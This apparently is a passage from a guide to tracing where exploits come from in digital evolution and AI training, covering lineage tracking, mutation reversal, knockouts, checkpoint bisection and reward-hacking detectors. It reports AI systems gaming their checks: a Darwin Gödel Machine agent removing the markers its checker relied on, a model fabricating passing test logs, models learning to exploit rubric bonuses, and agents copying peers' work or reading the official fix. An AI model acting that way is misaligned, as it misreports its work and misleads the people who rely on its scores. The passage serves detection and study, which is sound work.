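Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, compared schedules for choosing which fingerprints to keep. They ran simulations of 100,000 generations with exact tracking, worked out which fingerprints the survivors would have carried, and compared the trees rebuilt from those fingerprints with the true ones. A "steady" schedule keeps fingerprints at even intervals throughout history, while a "tilted" one keeps more of the recent ones. The tilted schedule usually gave better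 trees. The steady one did especially badly where successful organisms often took over the population, because nearly all the surviving branches were recent and fell into the same gap between fingerprints. The guide recommends a hybrid as the default, which splits the space between the two schedules.

The guide also suggests 256 bits of fingerprints per organism. With single-bit fingerprints and a tilted schedule, this dates a split to within about 13% of its age, even after a billion generations. A designer could date a split from 1,000 generations ago to within about 130 generations, but one from a million generations ago only to within about 130,000. Somebody who notices an exploit late will therefore get only a rough date for its origin. Saving some genomes as "fossils" during the run, which the guide advises for recording ancestral traits, helps here too, because fossils also carry fingerprints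 and the software can place them in the tree alongside living organisms.

The same 256 bits can hold 256 single-bit fingerprints or 32 one-byte ones. In the tests, trees built from one-byte fingerprints almost never grouped the wrong organisms together, but they often left the order of branching unresolved. Trees built from single-bit fingerprints had more errors but still matched more of the true tree overall. The better choice depends on the question. A designer who wants to know whether two cheating organisms inherited the trick from the same ancestor might prefer an unresolved answer to a wrong one, and so choose larger fingerprints.

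For a simulation on one processor, the guide still generally recommends direct tracking, because it is exact.

### A billion genomes

The most demanding tests of hereditary stratigraphy have used the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with more than 800,000 processor cores. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025), Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues ran populations of about 191 million organisms for 5 million generations, or 954 trillion births. Each run took 24 minutes. Every organism carried 64 single-bit fingerprints, and the researchers copied genomes off the chip throughout each run.

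Rebuilding the trees had been the slow part. When an organism has discarded a fingerprint, several paths through the tree may fit that organism. The older method searched ahead along all of them and repeated the search for each new organism. The new method adds a shortcut past the gap once and reuses it for later organisms. For 10,000 genomes, this cut the time from 15 minutes to about 3 seconds. Singhvi and colleagues then built two trees of a billion genomes each, in 2.6 and 2.9 hours.

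They checked accuracy on much smaller simulations, of 100 organisms over 500 generations, where they could also record the true tree. The error is the share of three-organism groups for which the two trees disagree about which two are the closest relatives:

| Single-bit fingerprints per organism | Average error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.3% |
| 16 | 19.1% |
| 32 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 2.1% |

Doubling the number of fingerprints roughly halved the error at first, and the last doubling cut it by more than three quarters. These figures may not hold for runs 10,000 times as long, and nobody has an exact record of such runs to check them against.

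Tolerance of missing data proved useful in work with a later version of the chip. Each of its 883,350 cores has only 48 kilobytes of memory, as Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust, but Verify*. They copied one genome from every core about 15 times a second and kept 1.1 billion of them, roughly one for every million organisms that had lived. In late February 2026, part of one row of cores began to corrupt data as it left the chip, which damaged about 0.03% of the genomes. The researchers could leave out the data from those cores, and they used the chip for another two months.

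The rebuilt trees also revealed a flaw in the simulation. Organisms could migrate between neighboring cores, and under neutral conditions their lineages should have moved at random, but many moved from the bottom of the chip to the top. Moreno and colleagues concluded that the migration process favored that direction and corrected the bias. Nothing suggests that the organisms were exploiting it, but a designer who looked only at their fitness would probably have missed it.

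### Measuring a lineage

A complete record is too large to read in full, so researchers summarize it. Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Tape of Life*, propose three kinds of measure for a single lineage and four for a whole tree. For the lineage measures, they treat a line of descent as a sequence of states, which can be individuals, genotypes (particular genomes), phenotypes (what the organisms do), or single traits.

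*Lineage length* is the number of states in the sequence, so it depends on what counts as a state. In one toy example, the same lineage has a length of eight when each individual counts as a state, four for genotypes, three for phenotypes and two for one chosen trait. A designer who already suspects an exploit can define the states as "uses the exploit" and "does not". A length of two then means that the exploit appeared once and stayed, while a greater length means that the lineage lost it at least once.

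*Mutation accumulation* is the number of mutations along the lineage or, for genomes made of continuous numbers, the total size of those mutations. Researchers often count beneficial, harmful and neutral mutations separately. Many neutral mutations suggest that the lineage spent much of its time drifting between equally good genomes. Harmful mutations are worth examining because they can precede an important gain, as happened on the line of descent to EQU.

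*Phenotypic volatility* is how often the phenotype changes along a lineage. Dolson and colleagues compare it with the number of different phenotypes in the lineage. The lineages A, B, C, D, E and A, B, A, B, A both change four times, but the second has only two phenotypes, so it must be cycling. For traits that vary continuously, such as speed, they use the variance along the lineage instead.

Designers also have to choose which lineage to measure, usually the ancestors of the fittest organism or of the most common type. If several successful groups coexist, these lineages may not represent the other groups, and a designer who examines only the fittest organism could miss an exploit elsewhere in the population. Designers can instead calculate the measures for every living organism and look at the average and the spread.

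### Measuring a tree

The *depth of the most recent common ancestor* is the number of steps from the first ancestor to the latest one that all living organisms share. It increases when one organism's descendants replace all other organisms. If it stays the same for a long time, at least two old branches have survived side by side.

The other three measures describe the part of the tree from that common ancestor to the living organisms. Dolson and colleagues give several versions of each and use these in their worked examples:

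- *Phylogenetic richness* is the number of entries in that part of the tree, including the common ancestor.
- *Phylogenetic divergence* is the average distance between two living organisms, in steps along the branches.
- *Phylogenetic regularity* is the variance of those distances. Despite the name, a higher number means a less regular tree.

Their first toy tree has a richness of 4, a divergence of 2 and a regularity of 0. These figures fit a common ancestor with three living offspring. The tree would then have four entries, and any two offspring would be two steps apart, one up to the ancestor and one back down. Since these distances are all equal, their variance is zero.

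Their second tree has a richness of 6, a divergence of 3.33 and a regularity of 1.33. One shape that gives these numbers has a common ancestor with two offspring, P and Q, both dead. P has two living offspring, A and B, and Q has one, C. That makes six entries. A and B are two steps apart, and each is four steps from C:

- Divergence: (2 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3.33
- Regularity: [(2 − 3.33)² + (4 − 3.33)² + (4 − 3.33)²] ÷ 2 = 1.33

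The second sum is divided by two because the usual formula for sample variance divides by one less than the number of values. Both trees have three living organisms, but those in the second have been evolving apart for longer, and two of them are more closely related to each other than to the third.

### When organisms have two parents

All these methods are simplest when each organism has one parent. With sexual reproduction, there is no single line to follow. The number of places in the family tree doubles with each generation back, reaching 1,024 after ten generations, though the same ancestor can fill several of them. *Phylotrack* cannot handle sexual populations unless the user tracks each gene separately. Moreno and colleagues point readers of their guide to a different library, APOGeT, instead.

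Dolson and colleagues suggest three ways to adapt the lineage measures:

- Follow each position in the genome separately. Each copy of a gene comes from only one parent, so it has an ordinary lineage, and the organism becomes a collection of lineages.
- Choose one parent as the official ancestor, and count whatever comes from the other as mutations. This gives a single line but discards half of the parentage.
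- Calculate the measure along every possible path back through the ancestors, and take the average.

The choice could determine whether a designer understands an exploit. Suppose an exploit needs two pieces of code, and an organism inherits one from each parent. If only one parent is recorded as the ancestor, the other parent's piece would look like a new mutation, although it may have existed in the population for a thousand generations. Tracing each position separately would show where both pieces came from, but not why they worked together. Averaging over all paths would probably obscure the point at which the pieces were combined.

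### Patterns that might point to an exploit

Dolson and colleagues designed their measures to study evolution and did not test whether the measures can detect exploits. A designer can still use them to decide where to look for exploits, but has to test the organisms themselves to confirm that an exploit caused a pattern.

In a *sweep*, the descendants of one organism take over the population. The most recent common ancestor moves forward in time, and richness and divergence drop. An exploit that scores much higher than legitimate solutions could well cause a sweep. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hacked program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its strategy through the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent inspect every program that passes evaluation and bars those it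 flags from becoming parents.

But legitimate improvements spread in the same way. In Avida, the descendants of an organism that gains the ability to perform EQU could sweep the population without exploiting anything. Dolson and colleagues ran 30 populations in each of four Avida environments, and in three of those environments, sweeps repeatedly wiped out most of the diversity. A sweep is therefore mainly useful for identifying which ancestors to examine and roughly when they lived. It is more suspicious if the score rises at the same time but a second measure of the same goal does not.

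A very short lineage may also deserve attention. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, with an archive of the variants. In one experiment, the goal was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The evaluation detected these claims with special markers in the agents' logs. One variant, node 114, reached a perfect score after only two modifications but had not solved the problem. Another, node 96, scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried several ways to remove the false claims.

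This striking contrast comes from only two variants, and short lineages are not unusual in such systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists them among the recurring inefficiencies of evolutionary code search. A long and uneven lineage is not a sign of trouble. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* notes that some ancestors with poor scores were instrumental in later breakthroughs.

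A lineage that cycles between behaviours may be responding to an environmental condition that also alternates. In one of their Avida environments, Dolson and colleagues rewarded the operation NAND and punished NOT, then repeatedly swapped the two. The successful lineages changed phenotype often but had relatively few distinct phenotypes. If a lineage switched between doing the intended task and taking a shortcut, the shortcut might be rewarded only at certain times, for example when the grader uses a particular set of tests. The designer could check this by plotting the lineage's changes alongside a log of the grader's activity.

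Cycling can have causes other than exploitation. A lineage may be hedging against an unpredictable environment. Coding agents may just be repeating themselves, since *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found searches that redid work they had earlier discarded.

If a task offers only one way to earn a reward, the best lineage should eventually replace the others. When two old branches persist instead, one of them may have found a source of reward that the designer did not know about. Old branches persisted for a legitimate reason in the fourth Avida environment, where each logic operation drew on its own limited pool of resources, so organisms that specialized in different operations could coexist.

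Other causes leave similar traces. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, tested three of them separately in a simple simulation with 32,768 organisms. The total distance between living organisms rose when selection was weak, when the population was spread over many islands, and when organisms occupied separate niches. A designer who saw only that increase could not tell which of the three had caused it, let alone whether an exploit was involved. Any simulation spread across many processors is likely to have something like islands, because organisms mostly compete with others on the same processor.

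Moreno and colleagues also found that in Avida, the same condition could change a measure in opposite directions in a tree of individuals and a tree of genotypes. A designer who compares a suspicious run with an ordinary one therefore has to record the same kind of tree for both runs. Even then, the comparison only identifies branches worth examining, and the designer still has to find out what their members are doing differently.

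## Finding the step at which a behaviour arose

A designer who has an organism's complete lineage can find when a behaviour arose by running the organism's ancestors one at a time. Comparing the genome of the earliest ancestor that shows the behaviour with its parent's identifies the change that completed the behaviour. Lenski and colleagues call this change the *pivotal mutation*. They use "pivotal" to mark a milestone, not to imply that earlier mutations were unimportant.

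EQU was a function the researchers wanted and rewarded, not an exploit. But the method can also be used on exploits, because it requires only saved ancestors, a test for the behaviour, and a way to edit a genome and run it again. The test is harder to find for an exploit, because Avida already checks for EQU, whereas an exploit passes the environment's own check. For the organisms that guessed 16-bit answers, a designer would have needed another test, such as longer inputs, before the ancestry could help.

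### The line of descent to EQU

The experiment started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any logic operation. When it ended, nearly 16,000 ancestral generations later, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common genotype back to that ancestor. Most offspring along the line were identical to their parents. The 344 that differed are the steps of the lineage. EQU first appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run.

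Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced it by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, immediately before EQU appeared, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, a simple operation whose reward doubles an organism's speed. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, yet it produced the mutation that gave rise to EQU.

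The EQU mutation also made the organism lose another operation, AND. Counting rewards alone, gaining EQU multiplied its speed by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4. It was therefore eight times as fast as its parent and about four times as fast as its grandparent, which explains why its descendants won.

EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed the one mutation that had removed NAND, so that harmful mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome.

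### Hitchhiking

A mutation *hitchhikes* when it spreads because it shares a genome with a beneficial mutation, whatever its own effect. Avida's organisms reproduce asexually in these experiments, so offspring inherit the whole genome, and every mutation still in the genome when EQU arose spread with it. The fact that a mutation came before EQU therefore doesn't show that EQU needed it.

Lenski and colleagues ran the experiment in 50 populations that differed only in their random numbers. EQU evolved in 23 of them, after 51 to 721 steps. In five of the 23, including the original case, the mutation immediately before the pivotal one was harmful. When the researchers reversed these five mutations, EQU disappeared in three organisms and survived in two.

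In all five cases, the lineage record shows a harmful mutation followed one step later by a breakthrough. The mutation made the breakthrough possible in three cases and was a hitchhiker that played no part in it in the other two, so the order of events can't show whether a harmful mutation mattered. Five cases are too few to estimate how often such mutations matter in general.

A mutation's initial harm is also a poor guide. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated a population of asexual RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones, partly because many of the harmful ones became beneficial while they were still spreading.

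Reversing a mutation shows only that one organism needed it. EQU could arise in other ways, and in 20 of the 23 populations it did not depend on a harmful step directly before it. Testing only the previous step also leaves out most of the history, since knockouts of the original organism showed that its EQU depended on 35 of its 60 instructions.

### Replaying from earlier points

An early event can also make a behaviour more likely to arise later. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, call this a *potentiating event*. To find one, the designer restarts evolution many times from populations saved at different points, with new random numbers each time, and counts how often the behaviour evolves. If it evolves much more often from one saved point than from the previous one, a potentiating event happened between them.

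They demonstrated this with small programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only 3 of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. For each of those three, the researchers ran 100 replays from every generation up to the solution. In one population, the success rate of the replays jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, although the solution did not appear until generation 75. Neither the best score in the population nor the dominant lineage changed at generation 39. The cause was presumably elsewhere in the population, so a designer who followed only that lineage would have missed it.

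Mutations can also come well before the behaviour they make more likely. Ferguson and Lalejini cite an earlier experiment on digital organisms in which one harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving associative learning by 64 percentage points. It occurred 26 steps before the mutation that produced the learning, so reversing only the step immediately before the learning appeared would have missed it.

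Replays can separate the effects of mutations that arrived together, as they did at the pivotal step in 4 of the 23 EQU populations. The designer builds one version of the organism with only the first mutation and another with only the second, then replays evolution from both versions and from the real parent and offspring.

Replaying histories takes a lot of computing, and the three replayed histories required roughly 37,000 additional runs. It is most useful for rare outcomes. If every population finds the same exploit, there is little history to explain, and the designer would do better to examine the environment.

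### When a language model writes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, a language model replaces random mutation. Each chosen agent reads its evaluation logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new variant joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, found that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool use when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote a test command and the results of six passing tests without running anything. Sakana AI explains that these fake logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as though its changes had passed.

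In the experiment meant to stop this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it made a real tool call. A checking program then looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would mean the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

Node 114, the variant that reached a perfect score after two modifications, had removed the markers, which the instructions prohibited. Without markers in the log, the model had none to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong. The archive contained the exact change, which a comment in the code describes as using a "structured format instead of text markers". A hurried reviewer could easily have mistaken it for tidying up. The agents couldn't see the checking program while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues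 report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the program.

Sakana AI says the traceable lineage let the developers catch the problem quickly. That is plausible, since they had only two modifications to read, and code is much easier to read than an Avida genome. But a language model can change dozens of lines in one step, so one modification may contain both a useful improvement and an exploit, which the designer then has to separate as with a double mutation. To run a test equivalent to the EQU reversal, the designer would restore the markers in node 114, leave its other changes in place and score it again. If the check then found imitated tool calls, the perfect score had depended on removing the markers.

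### Bisecting a training run

A designer can test the saved versions of a model in training, or *checkpoints*, much like the ancestors of an organism. Lenski and colleagues could afford to run every ancestor, but a language model may need hundreds of attempts at each checkpoint. *Bisection* reduces the number of checkpoints to test:

1. Test the first and last checkpoints. If only the last one shows the behaviour, the onset lies between them.
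2. Test the checkpoint halfway between.
3. If it shows the behaviour, continue with the earlier half. Otherwise, continue with the later half.
4. Repeat until the onset lies between two neighboring checkpoints.

Each round halves the range, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 checkpoints.

Bisection assumes that a behaviour stays once it has appeared. This assumption would have been wrong for NAND, which the line leading to EQU lost at step 110 and had again by step 306. In such cases, bisection can find one appearance and miss another. A designer can reduce this risk by first testing a few widely spaced checkpoints, though a brief appearance may still fall between them.

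A binary search for the step at which an exploit arose can go wrong if the exploit is rare. If a model uses it in 1% of its attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it, and one miss sends the search into the wrong half of the steps. The designer therefore needs to decide what rate counts as onset and run enough attempts to measure it.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) chooses checkpoints by reward. It starts with the earliest checkpoint, then selects the next one whose reward exceeds that of the last one selected by at least a set amount, and so on to the end of the run. It always includes the checkpoint with the highest reward. This concentrates the tests where the reward is rising, which makes sense if the exploit raises the reward. If an exploit replaced honest work without changing the reward, the change could fall between two selected checkpoints.

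Some behaviours develop too gradually to have a clear starting point. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to measure how far a model favours whatever the grader rewards. Researchers train two copies of the model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, graders reward one coding style and EU law requires another. In the other set, the two styles are swapped. The more the copies' code differs in the direction their graders reward, the more the model is seeking reward. Across several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, the model increasingly favoured the style that graders rewarded. Bisection would still identify a step at which such a trend began, but that step would depend mainly on the threshold.

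### An agent that dates the onset

To test a method for dating an exploit, researchers need runs in which they already know when the exploit began. Wang, Hao and colleagues created such runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In rubric-based training, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

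Because they recorded the score with and without the bonus, they could define the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the earliest and latest as a range. For the format bonus on instruction-following tasks, the range runs from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted the format gradually.

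Their detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language-model agent that sees only what an ordinary training team would have: the step number, prompt, answer, overall score and criteria. It has four groups of tools:

- *Inspect* reads the training records.
- *Analyze* checks for signs of known shortcuts, such as words that go with high scores.
- *Compute* runs Python code that the agent writes.
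- *Reason* keeps track of hypotheses and issues the verdict.

The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and measures how common it is. It then bisects the run to find the step at which the shortcut first appeared, and reads high-scoring answers to check the result. If the evidence supports no hypothesis, it stops without raising an alarm.

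The table compares the best version of this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same underlying model, and with a simpler monitor that reads the model's reasoning at fixed steps. The tasks are instruction following (IF) and health questions.

| Task and bonus | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
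| IF, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| IF, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Health, blessing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |

The detection agent's estimate of when the behaviour arose fell within the range in four runs and five or six steps outside it in the other two. The fixed monitor failed to detect the behaviour in half the runs. A polite closing looks normal in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when most late answers have one and few early answers do. The fixed monitor judged each checkpoint separately, so it could not make that comparison. It also read only 48 answers per run, three at each of 16 steps, which may partly explain why it did worse.

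The results are impressive, but the conditions were favorable. Each run had one planted shortcut. For repeated trials, the table gives the average date, so a single trial may be less accurate. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

The same runs suggest that something like hitchhiking happens in training. Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and divided the odds of finding each feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a bad one. For both kinds of task, the higher this ratio, the earlier the hacking began. The model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting self-praise, which had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, but only 68 to start exploiting blessings in health answers, which had a ratio of 1.02. One possible explanation, which six runs are too few to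 confirm, is that training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that often accompanies them becomes more common before the model starts to exploit it.

### Forecasting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of reward hacking before training starts. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts involve reward hacking. They found that models that hacked more often at the outset sometimes took longer to reach that point. Onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

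Their simulator ignores the model's weights. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, hacked or something else. At every step, it draws some imaginary attempts from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form, the update is

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β,

where the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The multiplier α strengthens or weakens a behaviour that already exists, and β can introduce one that the model has not yet shown on that problem. Both depend on what happened in the latest batch, including on other problems, so a hack that earns reward on one problem can spread to the rest.

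For example, suppose the probabilities for a problem are 38% correct, 2% hacked and 60% other. If the multipliers are 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9 respectively (invented values), and β is 0.01 for hacking only, the hacking rate doubles to about 4% in one step.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast eight different training plans for a model with 4 billion. Compared with real runs of each plan, the forecasts had an error of 11.3% in the median onset, the step at which hacking typically took over. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the simulator put all eight plans in the right order. Predicting five real runs of each plan from five others gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The onset step varies so much between runs that five runs give only a rough estimate, while the simulator can produce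 a hundred with little compute.

The forecasts also helped the researchers choose a training plan. They used the simulator to select four orderings of the training problems. In real training, the behaviour began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings of the same problems. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, made the behaviour begin earlier than many other orderings did.

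The simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems in which a detector has already labeled the hacking, so it can forecast the spread of a known exploit but not the appearance of a new one. Its threshold for onset is also high, and a model that hacks in 40% of its attempts has not reached it. Wang and colleagues use thresholds as low as 15% and count only top-scoring answers, so the onset steps in the two papers are not comparable.

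### No single mutation to revert

Even if a designer knows between which two checkpoints a language model acquired a behaviour, they cannot reverse a single mutation, as in the test that settled the EQU case. Each training step adjusts weights throughout the model at once.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged in the models examined. But the largest share changed, 31.5%, would be about 2.2 billion weights in a model with 7 billion, and the changed weights are scattered across nearly every part of the network. Restoring them all to their earlier values would undo everything the model learned during that training, including its legitimate skills.

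A designer can go back to a checkpoint from before the onset, repair the suspected flaw in the environment and resume training. As in a replay experiment, the designer should resume several runs with the repair and several without it, because the onset varies between identical runs and a single run without the exploit is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Designers can also look for the cause in what the training rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Tracing this habit involved the same problems as tracing an exploit, although it wasn't one, since the models were still answering the questions. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions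 of "goblin".

They compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. They also tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. It grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that it had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

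The evidence points clearly to that reward, but the reward may not have favoured the word "goblin" itself. It was for a playful style, and outputs that mention goblins may simply be more playful than others. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same output and scoring it again. OpenAI dealt with both possibilities by removing the reward and filtering the creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

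## Knockouts: testing what a behaviour depends on

In a knockout, a designer disables one part of an agent or its environment and runs the agent again to see which behaviours disappear. This requires no record of ancestry. The mutation that completes a behaviour usually depends on many older pieces of the genome, and knockouts also find these pieces, which are easy to overlook in a lineage.

### Replacing one instruction at a time

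Lenski and colleagues applied this method to the first organism that performed EQU in their main experiment. Its genome had 60 instructions, and they tested every one:

1. Replace the instruction with a null instruction, which does nothing.
2. Run the altered organism, and record whether it can still replicate and which logic functions it performs.
3. Compare the result with that of the unaltered organism.
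4. Restore the original instruction and go on to the next.

They combined the results in a table with a row for each instruction and columns for replication and the nine logic functions. Each cell shows whether the knockout destroyed the function, produced a new one or made no difference.

Replacing an instruction isolates its effect better than deleting it. Avida gives organisms processing time in proportion to their genome length, so a deletion would also change how much time the organism gets. The replacement must also be inert. Avida's `nop-A` ("no operation") instruction can still change which register the preceding instruction uses.

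EQU disappeared when the researchers replaced any one of 35 instructions. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and three were necessary for replication. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, and 26 of those were already in the lineage before any organism performed EQU. The knockouts showed that EQU depended on these 26 earlier changes as well as the single pivotal mutation the researchers had found by tracing the lineage.

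Many single changes could destroy EQU, but it survived to the end of the experiment because its reward was so large that selection eliminated the organisms that lost it. A well-rewarded exploit could persist in the same way.

An exploit is harder to diagnose when it shares instructions with a legitimate function. Disabling a shared instruction removes both, so the designer learns little about the exploit in particular. In the EQU organism, 13 instructions were necessary for EQU but for none of the simpler functions, so a designer would study those first.

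Designers can knock out something the intended task requires, as well as something the suspected exploit requires. If the agent still earns its reward without something the task requires, it may be exploiting the environment. For example, some early Avida organisms guessed 16-bit answers. Knocking out the instructions that read inputs should remove the reward from an organism that computes its answers, but not from one that guesses without using its inputs.

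### Redundancy

Lenski and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first EQU organism from each of the 23 populations that evolved the function. The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count was below the 19 instructions in the researchers' own hand-written program because that genome was partly redundant. Some of its instructions could stand in for others, so disabling one at a time did not reveal everything the organism used. The researchers found this by examining the genome more closely. They had not proved that 19 was the minimum, so the low count could also have meant that evolution had found a shorter program.

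For example, a toy genome of six instructions contains two copies of the instruction that calculates the answer, and either copy is enough.

| Instruction replaced | Logic function | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inputs | Lost | Kept |
| Calculate (copy 1) | Kept | Kept |
| Calculate (copy 2) | Kept | Kept |
| Write the output | Lost | Kept |
| Copy the genome | Kept | Lost |
| Filler | Kept | Kept |

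According to this table, the logic function depends on only two instructions, reading and writing. But the organism needs at least three to perform it, because one has to calculate the answer. The two copies also have the same result in the table as the filler.

To tell them apart, the designer has to disable both copies at once. A genome of *n* instructions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for the toy genome. A genome of 60 instructions has 60 single knockouts but 1,770 double ones. The longest of the 23 EQU genomes had 356 instructions, so testing all its pairs would take 63,190 runs. Testing every pair would still miss a function with three interchangeable copies. To find one, the designer would have to test groups of three, and a genome of 60 instructions has 34,220 of those.

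The designer can use fewer runs by leaving harmless knockouts in place. In the toy genome, the designer disables the first copy, sees that the function survives, and leaves it disabled. Disabling the second copy now destroys the function, so the designer restores that copy. After one pass through the genome, the remaining instructions are those for reading, one copy of the calculation, and writing. This takes only one run per instruction, but it finds only one set of instructions that works. Starting with the other copy would have produced a different set.

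Moreno, Haynes and colleagues (2025), in *Gene duplications potentiate adaptive evolution of complex traits*, measured how much redundancy can distort the count. They duplicated a random stretch of each of a set of evolved Avida genomes. In the cases where this did not change the organism's fitness, single knockouts then identified 6.8 fewer necessary instructions on average. Counts from single knockouts, including the 35 for the original EQU organism, are therefore minimum estimates.

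### Cells with no connection

Knockouts can also reveal that a designer's map of the connections is incomplete. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit to tell tones apart on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections software can reconfigure. Thompson measured each candidate's performance on a real chip rather than in simulation. The circuit occupied a 10 × 10 block of cells.

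The experimenters did a knockout on the circuit by holding a cell's output at a fixed value, the hardware equivalent of a null instruction. They could fix many cells without affecting performance, but the circuit performed worse when they fixed certain cells that had no wired path to its output. As McDaniel explains in lecture slides on the experiment, one might assume that such a circuit needs at most the cells with a path to the output. The obvious way to simplify it, tracing the wiring back from the output and removing every other cell, would therefore have removed cells that affected its performance.

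Those cells must have influenced the rest of the circuit in a way the wiring diagram doesn't show, presumably through the physics of the chip. Because Thompson measured fitness on real hardware, evolution could use any physical effect that raised the score. The circuit did distinguish the tones, but someone who needed a design that worked on any chip of that type could reasonably call this an exploit.

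Language-model agents can also have connections that their designers did not list. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, reports an audit of its earlier version, which found that agents had copied from other agents' earlier attempts in 6% of the runs. They could reach those attempts because the agents shared a host computer. A designer who tested only the files supplied with the task would have missed this copying.

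### Randomizing an order

It is often easier to knock out part of the environment than part of the agent, especially if the agent is a neural network with no list of instructions to work through. For example, the networks in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune relied on the alternating order of food and poison.

Lehman and colleagues explain that the experiment was about catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a network already knows. Each network encountered the same objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them, so that it could learn which were safe. When food and poison alternate, the networks' rule of reversing their last response is right for every object after the first. When the order is random and both are equally common, the rule is right about half the time, no better than guessing.

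Randomizing the order is a well-targeted knockout because it removes the pattern and keeps the objects, the rewards and the number of encounters. A network that had learned to recognize poison would do equally well in either order. The complementary test would have been to blind the networks to the objects. This should have reduced their performance only slightly, since they hardly used that information.

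### Removing later history

Coding tasks often start from a version of a real project saved just before its developers fixed a bug. The agent has to find its own fix, but the project's Git history may still contain later changes, including the developers' fix. Designers can delete the later history, leave the working files unchanged, and compare scores.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports this test on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 public software-repair tasks. The researchers ran 13 models with and without the later history available. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of six models solved. The last column gives the percentage solved in a run where the model had displayed the exact change containing the official fix.

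| Model | With later history | Without it | Fall | Solved after viewing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
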